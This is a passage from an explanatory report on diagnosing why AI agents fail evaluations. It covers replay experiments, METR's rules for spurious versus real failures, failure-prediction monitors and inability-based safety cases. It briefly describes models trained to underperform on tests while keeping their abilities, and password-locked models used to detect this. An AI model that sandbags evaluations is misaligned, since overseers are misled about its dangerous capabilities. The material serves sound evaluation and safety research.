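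Restarts can succeed fairly often, even on failures that look persistent. When Canale and Soulis restarted their 62 failures from random steps, keeping the agent's own action at that step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The replays they had used to select these failures, all from one fixed point, had succeeded only 3.5% of the time. Many of the random steps probably came before the real mistake, giving the agent another chance to avoid it. Selection may also explain some of the gap, because the runs with the worst replay results include some that were merely unlucky.

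Restarting from the beginning is less informative because it changes every earlier decision too. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. A full rerun reproduced the original failure only 67.97% of the time, even with the model at temperature zero. Yet full retries, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. Most of the reruns that avoided the original failure must therefore have failed in some other way, so the disappearance of the original mistake on a rerun doesn't show that the agent can do the task.

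Luan and colleagues then replayed the recorded model and tool outputs up to a suspicious step and let the system run live from there. This reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time. When they gave the system evidence of what had gone wrong at that step, a single attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures, about three times as many as the best full-retry method repaired in three attempts. The remaining 80% may include failures that a different correction would have fixed.

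All these experiments assume that the restored state matches the original, but a snapshot can leave out part of it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed sequence of actions in place of a model. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. Once they saved and restored that as well, all 24 states matched the original run.

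The final grades were the same in every case, so nobody would have found the fault by comparing passes and failures. It is unknown whether a fault like this would change a real agent's behaviour. The fix is to compare a restored, unaltered run with the original as well as with other copies. Canale and Soulis do something similar by repeating every recorded action and checking that each tool output matches the original byte for byte. This works because their simulated retailer is fully deterministic. An evaluator whose agent uses live websites, or a model on a company's servers, usually can't reproduce a run exactly and has to rely on many runs of each kind.

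### Supplying a missing fact or plan

Sometimes the suspected cause is that the agent lacked a fact or had a poor plan. If it succeeds when given the missing fact, it could do the rest of the task. This doesn't show whether the agent should have found the fact by itself. The least intrusive way to test that is to tell the agent where to find the fact without revealing it.

Many of the corrections in ReplayRCA made the agent read a document or an order that it had skipped. These corrections raised the success rate by 41.1 points on average, compared with 46.5 for corrections that redid the faulty action. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different failures. Still, the agents could evidently use the information once they had it.

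Some of the tasks included images, such as photographed forms and packing labels. In 17 of the 33 failures on these tasks, the agent had never opened an image. Corrections raised its success rate by 50.2 points in those cases, but by only 27.6 points in the failures where it had looked at the images. Two of the diagnosing models couldn't process images but did about as well as the others, since telling the agent to open the attachment was often enough.

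A hint can also give away too much. If the evaluator supplies the answer, or a plan so detailed that the agent only has to follow it, success is little evidence of the agent's ability. Canale and Soulis guarded against this by deleting free-text fields from the replacement actions, so that the diagnosing model couldn't use them to pass along instructions.

Ma and colleagues tested larger changes. Their system, DoVer, divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, proposes a hypothesis about what went wrong in each, and edits either the plan or an instruction from one agent to another. The agents, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, then continued from the edited point in three separate runs. Ma and colleagues counted a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit but made little or no progress.

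| Tasks | Edits tested | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, and it did, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened that file in the original run, so the diagnosis was wrong.

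In most of the inconclusive cases, the agents didn't carry out the edit, so the rerun couldn't test the suspected cause. An evaluator should confirm that a change took effect before drawing conclusions from the result.

The experiment's weakness is that its main results include no unaltered runs from the same points. If such runs succeeded 30% of the time, a useless edit would still get at least two successes out of three 22% of the time, and Ma and colleagues would call the hypothesis validated. At a 10% success rate, this would happen only 3% of the time. They also tried two methods that criticise the final answer and ask for a better one. Neither repaired any of 26 failures, but this doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded if restarted midway without an edit.

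Changing what the agent reads doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has deleted a file, correcting its notes won't bring the file back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark where coding agents fix several bugs in a row. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each bug from a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. To measure the full effect of an early mistake, an evaluator has to repair both what the agent reads and the files, or restart from before the mistake.

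Sometimes an agent already has the information it needs but treats it differently depending on where it came from. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, Chen and colleagues presented models with the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when it appeared as a message. A model that lets its own error stand may therefore be able to recognise it.

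### Changing the scaffold

Some failures persist whatever hints the agent gets, because it lacks a tool. Ma and colleagues noticed that their browsing agent kept scrolling one page at a time when told to go to the bottom of an article, and that it couldn't read PDF files. They added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and fixed the PDF handling. Three previously inconclusive cases then became solvable with the same kind of edits as before, so the model had already been capable of its part of these tasks.

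A new scaffold often changes several things at once, so a higher score may not come from the change the evaluator meant to test. For example, if the new scaffold makes six attempts and keeps the best, a fair comparison gives the old scaffold six attempts and the same way of choosing between them.

Leaderboards offer evidence about how much scaffolds matter in general. Bulut treats an agent's ability on the Rasch model's scale as the sum of a part from the language model, a part from the scaffold, and a part specific to the pairing, since a scaffold may suit one model better than another. Across 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, the language model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability between agents (1.66), the scaffold for 38% (1.19), and the pairing for 9% (0.29).

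The 38% for scaffolds is unreliable because most teams ran their model in only one scaffold. Suppose model A scores 70% in scaffold S, model B scores 50% in scaffold T, and nobody has tried any other combination. The 20-point gap could come entirely from the models or entirely from the scaffolds. In Bulut's data, 93 of the 111 models appear in just one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds have just one model. For most of these runs, the statistical model's starting assumptions largely determine how much of the result it attributes to the AI model and how much to the scaffold.

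Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides a second check because many of its models appear in several scaffolds.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 that truly cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
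| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 that truly cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 35 runs cover only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the true value of the 14% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. But the Terminal-Bench results support the same conclusion, so it is fairly likely that models account for most of the differences on both leaderboards.

The scaffold can still matter for a particular failure. Models improved so much between October 2023 and September 2026, when the SWE-bench runs took place, that even a large scaffold effect would be a small share of the total. In the 35 crossed runs, the scaffold variance of 0.85 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.92 on the ability scale. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task would have a 72% chance in a scaffold one standard deviation better. With the Terminal-Bench variance of 0.22,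 its chance would rise to 62%. These are correlations, since the teams chose their own combinations, but they suggest that a different scaffold is worth trying before blaming the model.

Researchers disagree about whether the effects of the model and the scaffold add. If they do, a scaffold that helps one model helps every model by the same amount on the ability scale. Ge and colleagues reported that a purely additive statistical model was adequate. Bulut reports that Liu and colleagues found the opposite on the SWE-bench data, where the better of two scaffolds for one model was sometimes the worse for another, and six of their nine tests for such interactions were significant.

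Bulut's results fall between these positions. The effects of model and scaffold are not strictly additive on either benchmark, but the departures are small. The clearest departure is in a scaffold from the company EPAM, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result (53%) but GPT-4o solved only 26% of tasks, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. But when Bulut compared pairs of models that shared the same two scaffolds, the models' ranking changed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. Some of the apparent interaction between model and scaffold may come from differences between scaffold versions and variation between repeated runs.

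Adding the two effects predicts total scores reasonably well. When Bulut predicted combinations that the analysis hadn't seen, the error averaged 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, though, averaging the same model's other runs did equally well. Neither side of the dispute can show whether a missing tool caused a particular failure, so an evaluator still has to rerun the task with the tool installed to find out.

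### Training the model

Training is the largest change an evaluator can make, and its results are the hardest to interpret because it can create an ability as well as reveal one. If a few examples of correct tool use fix an agent's failures on many unrelated tasks, the agent probably already had the underlying ability. If it needs thousands of worked solutions and improves only on similar tasks, it more likely learned something new. A sensible control is to give a copy of the model the same amount of training on examples that don't address the suspected problem.

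METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation recommend giving a model at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent before testing it for dangerous abilities. One reason is that somebody might steal the model and train it further. Another is that a developer could train a model to fail the exact tasks in the test while keeping most of the relevant abilities. Evaluators can check whether their methods would reveal a hidden ability by trying them on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password.

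### METR's rules for what may be fixed

The same guidelines are the origin of many of the working rules in this area. They address an obvious problem, which is that evaluators who may correct any failure they like can produce almost any score. METR divides failures into three types:

| Type | How to recognise it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly all tasks | Refusal, cut-off instructions, submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left |
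| Real | No obvious fix | Faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, losing track of earlier information |
| Tradeoff | A fix for this task may cause problems on others | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out |

Of the five causes of failure in the opening section, METR would call broken tests, set-up faults and refusals spurious, and missing ability real. It has no separate category for slips. METR advises evaluators to call an error that comes from the model's behaviour spurious only if an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. For example, always underestimating how many tokens a job will take is a spurious problem, while estimating too high on some jobs and too low on others is a real one.

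This seems to contradict the usual reading of repeated runs, in which a consistent failure suggests inability and an occasional one suggests a slip. But METR wants to know what a little more work on the agent could achieve, and a consistent bias is easy to train away or correct in the prompt, while scattered errors have no single fix.

A similar rule applies when an agent fails because it lacks information. A failure caused by not knowing today's date is spurious, because one line in every prompt would supply the date. But the failure is real if the agent needed a hint that would help with only one task, and the evaluator is not allowed to give that hint on the final test.

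On the development set of tasks, evaluators may improve the agent however they like, and they continue until they have fixed every spurious failure and addressed either all the major types of failure or the five most important. On the final test, they may still correct spurious failures but not real ones. To correct a spurious failure, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They can either treat tradeoffs as spurious failures or try to fix them on the development set and accept any that remain.

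An outside reviewer can check this work by reading the transcripts from the final test. Every run that counts as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer looks for spurious failures that the evaluators should have corrected, and checks their reasons for leaving the others. Acceptable reasons include that the problem never appeared on the development set, or that the evaluators tried to fix it there and couldn't. The evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to find one.

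This procedure can raise a score by luck, just as a correction without a control can. Suppose an agent passes 30% of its runs, and the evaluators call 70% of its failures spurious, apply a fix that does nothing and rerun each of those tasks once. The score rises to 45%, because 49% of all runs get a second attempt and 30% of those succeed. Rerunning the same tasks without the fix would show that the gain came from luck, but METR's steps for correcting failures don't include this. An overestimate may be acceptable when the goal is to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the fixes worked.

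METR had not yet run a full evaluation using this scheme, or shown by experiment that the three types are natural groups that behave as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In the overview of its evaluation resources, METR also says that the process is labour-intensive and that misclassified failures can make the estimate too high or too low.

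### The o1 evaluations and what came after

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, reports that o1-preview, one of the company's first reasoning models, did worse than public models in METR's basic scaffold, where it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. METR then built a scaffold better suited to the model, and o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. METR judged that only "a small proportion" of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations. METR wrote in its own summary that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini could do.

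That December, OpenAI's second *o1 system card* (2024) included an estimate of how many failures were spurious. METR had tested an early version of the full o1 model with a scaffold that chose among six options at each step, and the model performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. Even with this scaffold, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR also didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Fixing the spurious causes wouldn't necessarily have made 70% of the failed runs succeed, because an agent that calls a tool correctly may still fail at the next step.

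METR's later work has shifted its emphasis to time horizons, which it has reported since 2025, and to company-level risk. METR's *November 2025 progress report* sets out plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, using evidence from real-world effects, capability tests, extrapolation and information from the companies. Neither method explains why a particular run failed. For that, the closest successors to METR's sorting of failures are replay experiments like those of Canale and Soulis, which measure how much a correction helps rather than relying on an evaluator's judgment of whether a failure looks easy to fix.

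## Does a failure predictor see the run or only the task?

Reading and replaying failed runs is slow, so several teams have built software that monitors an agent and estimates the risk of failure during a run. They mostly want to save money by stopping runs that are likely to fail, but a good predictor would also help with diagnosis. If the estimated risk jumps at step 12 on a task that the agent usually passes, step 12 is a sensible place to look for an avoidable mistake. This works only if the predictor responds to what happens in the run. If it only detects hard tasks, it gives an evaluator little more than another difficulty estimate.

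The predictors use different evidence. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching, editing and executing, and estimates the risk of failure partly from how often each activity occurs and how unusual the transitions between them are. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to judge a run from its three latest steps. They first judge the run at step 5, then again every three steps. The tool in *EarlyEval* (2026) calculates confidence scores for success and failure after every step, and halts the run when either is high enough.

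Researchers usually score these tools by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one. On complete runs, Cho and colleagues report 0.941 for the telecom tasks in τ²-bench and 0.799 for coding runs with a scaffold called SWE-agent. These scores look high, but they pool runs from many different tasks.

### Two Django tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two coding tasks to show what can go wrong. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor that ignores the run could give every attempt its task's failure rate as the risk, which is 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973.

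The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which form 100 failure-success pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and get the same risk, and each tie counts as half right. The last pair is the easy task's only failure and the hard task's only success, which the predictor ranks in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900. Within either task it is 0.500, because the predictor gives every attempt at that task the same risk.

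The researchers split the overall score into two parts:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross.

A_pool is the pooled AUROC, over all pairs. A_within is the within-task AUROC, over pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task. A_cross is the AUROC over the remaining pairs, and w is the share of same-agent, same-task pairs. In the Django example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988.

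The share w shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds tasks. A benchmark with 250 copies of each Django task would have 250 times as many same-task pairs but 62,500 times as many pairs in total, so w would fall to 0.07%. Almost all of the pooled score would then come from comparing runs of different tasks. A predictor that can spot failing runs and one that ignores the run would both get high pooled scores, so the pooled score can't distinguish them.

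Within-task AUROC is also limited because it can be computed only for mixed units, those with at least one success and one failure. It therefore provides no information about tasks that an agent always fails.

### How far difficulty alone can go

This split was applied to four public collections of repeated runs. The last column shows w, the share of pairs with the same agent and task.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Same agent and task |
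|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, coding | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench, coding | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench, ten fields | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, coding | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.068% |

The last collection also has 5,000 runs by a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same 500 tasks. In the SWE-rebench and Laguna-XS.2 runs, each from a single model, more than 99.93% of the comparisons are between different tasks.

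For the SWE-agent runs, a predictor based only on how often the same model failed the same task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. The pooled score is as good as the best published results, although the predictor uses nothing from the run. It needs earlier attempts at the task, but cruder information about the task can also predict failure well. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own difficulty ratings and subject labels scored 0.826, while predictors that used the run scored 0.732 to 0.752.

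Differences between agents can also inflate a pooled score. Krsteski and Meyer, for example, got 0.715 by treating every task as equally difficult. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the score to 0.806, even though that average can't rank tasks within a benchmark.

Three of the four collections consist of coding tasks, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also checked the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. They found similarly small values of w and similarly high scores from difficulty alone. They didn't test run-based predictors on these tasks, so their findings about those predictors apply mostly to coding.

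### How much the run adds

The researchers then trained predictors on the first few turns of each run, using features such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the variety of tools. These are the results for the SWE-agent runs:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
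| None (past failure rate) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The run contains some information about its outcome, and more of it appears in later turns. Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could have distorted the trend, but the within-task score also rose among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10. On the SWE-rebench runs, however, the score stayed at about 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20.

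Published tools did no better early in a run. The researchers rebuilt the predictor of Cho and colleagues and got a pooled score of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the original 0.799. After one turn, its within-task score was 0.507. The *EarlyEval* tool reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, which can only have come from recognising tasks. Its within-task score was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

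An agent's internal states might contain warning signs that never appear in its text, so the researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of the two models in Latent Programming Horizons. Over the first ten turns, the average within-task scores were 0.513 and 0.509. For Laguna-XS.2, the data rule out a true score above roughly 0.55, but not a small effect.

Failures by stronger models were harder to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, capability and within-task AUROC had a correlation of −0.66. AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual scores are noisy. Each model has about 29 mixed units on average, with three runs per unit, so guessing alone would give scores with a standard deviation of nearly 0.08. In the SWE-agent runs, AUROC after ten turns was also lower for the largest Llama model (0.569) than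 for the smallest (0.636). Perhaps weak agents fail in visible ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong agent's failed run looks much like a successful one.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Divergent Paths*, that a classifier can distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task. They collected 50 runs per task from three models on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept only tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed. They trained each classifier on about 33 labelled runs of one task and used it to predict the outcomes of that task's remaining runs. The best such classifier for each model and benchmark had a within-task AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95.

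These scores are much higher than those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. For these scores, Gill and colleagues used complete runs and classifiers trained on labelled successes and failures from the same task. Their tasks also didn't involve coding. Their method suits training, where a model attempts each task many times anyway, and it cut the computation in one training experiment by up to 47.3% with little loss of performance. An evaluator with one failed run on a new task doesn't have the labelled examples the method needs.

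### The same problem in reasoning

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Yigit Utku Bulut, 2026) found the same confusion in research on models that reason without tools. Several studies had trained classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal states to predict whether it would answer correctly. The studies reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases after only the first few tokens.

Bulut first tried a predictor that scores each attempt by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, without using the reasoning or the question. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, it had an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to use.

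Bulut then rebuilt one of the published probes on a data set with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within problems, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near 0.5 at all ten points tested, up to token 512. The pooled score fell to about 0.56 by token 32. Bulut attributes this to traces of the question in the early internal states, which fade as the model writes. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a gap between prediction across questions and prediction within them.

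A follow-up check found a real signal on three of the 22 problems with enough mixed results. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning. The probe could detect this slip from the first tokens. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

The original study used one attempt per problem, so w is exactly zero and researchers can't compare attempts at the same problem to tell a bad attempt from a hard problem. They can instead check whether the predictor beats one given only the question. Liang and colleagues also ran each agent once per task, so their monitor's AUROC of 0.642 at step 5 may reflect the task, the run or both.

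### Checkpoints at a fraction of the run

Some studies test a predictor when a run is, for example, 25% complete. This gives the predictor information that nobody has while the agent is still working. Suppose a successful run lasts 20 turns and a failed one lasts 100. At the 25% mark, the predictor has 5 turns of the first run and 25 of the second, so the number of turns alone shows which run will be longer. If failed runs tend to be longer, the predictor can score well just by counting turns.

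Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with their version of Cho and colleagues' predictor. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of the run visible. Total length alone scored 0.614. About half of the predictor's apparent advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, therefore disappeared when it used only information available at the time.

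This is a problem for Lee's proposal to restart runs that have strayed from the usual tools by the time they are 75% complete. Lee compares runs within units, so task difficulty can't inflate the results, but a live monitor can't determine when a run is 75% complete. It could check at round 15 instead, since the tasks take about 20 rounds on average. But a run that will last 60 rounds would be only 25% complete by then, and Lee found no clear difference between successful and failed runs that early. The proposal needs to be tested again at fixed rounds before anyone can say how much it would help.

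### Choosing tasks or aborting runs

A predictor that detects only task difficulty can still help decide which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared selecting tasks in this way with aborting runs by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Each time a policy picked a task, they drew one of its recorded runs at random, subtracted the run's tokens from the budget and counted the task as solved if the run had succeeded.

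With 2 million tokens, working through the tasks in turn solved 53 of the 500 tasks with the Qwen model. Starting with the tasks that promised the most success per token, judged by the other model's success rates, solved 167. Perfect knowledge of the Qwen model's own success rates would have solved 173. (All the policies that weighed cost used average costs from the complete set of runs, which a real user wouldn't have at the start.)

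Stopping runs that looked bad after five turns didn't help. On 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, it solved no more tasks than attempting them in order, and 17 to 49 fewer than choosing tasks well. Combining the two methods solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than only choosing tasks well, a difference that may be due to chance.

Weak predictions are of little use for deciding when to abandon a run. Suppose a fresh run succeeds half the time, and a run in progress has already used 30% of its tokens. Finishing it takes only 70% as many tokens as a fresh run, so it's worth abandoning only if its chance of success has dropped below 0.7 × 50% = 35%. If the risk scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves with equal spread, a monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 would stop only about one in 3,000 failed runs. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would stop 62% of the failed runs, but also 12% of the successful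 ones.

Simulating monitors of different quality gave a similar result. Aborting began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The actual early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. On the SWE-rebench tasks, even a perfect monitor made no difference at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and helped only at 25 million. This is probably because a small budget goes mostly to easy tasks, which leaves few failures to catch.

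Monitoring also costs money. Liang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than their other monitors but raised the cost per solved task by 35%. Their own small monitor lowered the cost by 4.5% in one setting while keeping 99% of the successes, and by more on a more expensive benchmark. The saving is real, but some of it may come from giving up on hard tasks, and they didn't compare it with the saving from skipping those tasks.

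Replaying recorded runs can't show what an agent would do after a warning or a fresh start. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) finds that intervening during a run also disrupts runs that would have succeeded. It estimates that even perfect prediction would raise success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested restarts with real agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its monitor was trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. It flags no failures in the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that the signal appears late. The monitor did use information from the run. At a setting that wrongly stopped 15% of successful runs, it caught 58.1% of failures, but only 44.9% when the researchers removed the recent steps from its input. So it could have made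 most of its detections from the task description and the elapsed time.

At a looser setting, the monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. Roughly 23 of these would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Restarting them from scratch turned 4.6 of the failures into successes and 4.4 of the successes into failures, so the success rate barely changed, from 66.6% to 66.8%. The new runs succeeded about 20% of the time when the stopped run would have failed, and about 73% of the time when it would have succeeded. The new runs had no access to the old ones, so the gap between these rates must come from differences between the tasks.

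Wang and colleagues did much better when they gave the new run the stopped run's code edits, which it could use or ignore. This rescued 6.6 failures and lost only 1.4 successes per 100 runs, raising the success rate to 71.8% while using 44% more tokens. Many of the stopped runs evidently contained useful work, including some that would have failed.

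## Using the diagnosis in a safety case

If an agent keeps failing to break into a test network, its developer may use those failures as evidence that it's safe to release. This evidence is weak if the developer misdiagnoses the failures, because an agent that refused the task or made a mistake near the end may still be able to break in.

Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. The practice comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making, and now features in leading AI developers' safety policies (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The writer typically starts with one broad claim, breaks it into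 narrower claims and gives evidence for each. In the older industries, engineers build a system to a specification, so much of the evidence comes from the design. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, so they have to rely more on test results.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one kind of safety case that uses an inability argument, which claims that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned or that its safeguards work.

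### From "it failed" to "it can't"

Goemans and colleagues (2024) offer a template for an inability argument about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer describes how someone could cause harm with the model, chooses proxy tasks that stand in for those attacks, decides on the test conditions and runs the tests. To get from failed proxy tasks to the conclusion that the model can't cause the harm, four things have to be true:

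1. The model really attempted the tasks, with working tools and a fair grader.
2. It failed because it lacked the ability, and not because it slipped.
3. Any model able to cause the harm would pass the proxy tasks.
4. Real users won't get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

Diagnosing the failed runs helps only with the first two. The third is easy to get wrong because a harder proxy task can look more rigorous but weaken the argument. A model may fail the proxy and still manage the easier attack it represents.

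| Cause of the failures | Support for "it can't do this" |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | Good, for this model with these tools and this budget |
| Slips | Some, but only while slips stay frequent |
| Refusals, broken tools, faulty graders | None |

Refusals can support a different argument, that the model's safeguards will stop people from misusing it. But then the developer has to show that users can't get around the refusals, which a capability test doesn't measure.

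Slips are harder to handle in a safety case. By the p^n formula given earlier, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 100-step attack in about 5% of runs, and an evaluator who runs it 40 times has a 14% chance of seeing no successes. If the next model gets 99% of steps right, it will succeed 37% of the time.

An attacker may not have to wait for the next model. If they can divide the attack into ten stages, check each one and repeat any that fails, the original agent will need an average of about 14 stage attempts in total to complete all ten. Anyone making an inability argument that rests on slips therefore also has to explain why nobody could catch and correct them.

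### No successes in 40 runs

Say an agent attempts a hacking exercise 40 times and never succeeds. The formula given earlier for zero successes puts the 95% ceiling on its success rate at 7.2%. The evaluator then reads the trajectories and finds that the agent refused in eight runs and lost its network connection in four. That leaves 28 genuine failures, so the ceiling rises to 10.1%.

Both figures depend on assumptions that may matter more than the 12 lost runs. The formula treats the runs as independent attempts with the same chance of success. An evaluator who drops 12 of them also assumes that they would have gone much like the rest. If the agent tended to refuse when it had found a way in, the evaluator has dropped the runs that were most likely to succeed.

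The problem is worse when the runs cover several exercises. If the 40 runs were four attempts at each of ten exercises, and the 12 lost runs were every attempt at three of them, the other 28 runs provide no direct evidence about those three. This could easily happen, because a model is more likely to refuse the exercises that look most dangerous.

Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can retry. At a success rate of 10.1%, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. At 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. To claim with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%. That would take more than 5,800 failed attempts in a row.

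These are upper limits, and the agent's true success rate may be zero. Retrying also helps only if the attacker can recognise a success and failed attempts don't alert the target. But 40 failures can't rule out much by themselves, so the evaluator needs to know how the agent failed. If it never got past the first of five stages in any of the 28 genuine attempts, it's probably a long way from succeeding. An agent that reached the last stage every time would also score zero, but a small improvement might be enough for it to succeed.

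### Two ways to sort failures wrongly

An evaluator who calls real failures spurious will overstate the danger, and the developer may then hold back a harmless model or pay for unnecessary safeguards. The opposite mistake will understate the danger, and the developer may release a model that can do serious harm.

The second mistake is usually worse, so it makes sense to lean towards the first. For example, suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, and that the model is dangerous if its failures were spurious. If p is the chance that they were spurious, restricting the model is better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 5%. The factor of 20 is invented, and for a catastrophe it would be far higher. METR's sorting rules, described earlier, also favor the first mistake.

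Overstating the danger causes a less obvious problem. If evaluators excuse enough failures, every model looks dangerous and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

### How developers treat failed runs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example of both risks. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI uses 80% as a warning level. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions or answered them only partly. When OpenAI counted all of these as successes, the score rose to 90.00%.

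SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. On OpenAI's test, this method would give 63.33 / (100 − 26.67), or about 86%. Astra exceeds the warning level with either correction, so a developer who relied on the raw score would have been falsely reassured.

Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but a model that refused every question would score 100%. The adjusted score can therefore rise because a model refuses more often, and OpenAI attributes very large jumps on some of its biological tests mostly to safety training. Leaving refusals out avoids this problem, but it assumes the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

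A better method is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is meant to comply with requests that the released version would refuse. OpenAI did this for its more advanced biological tests, which check for signs that a model could help experts design new threats.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
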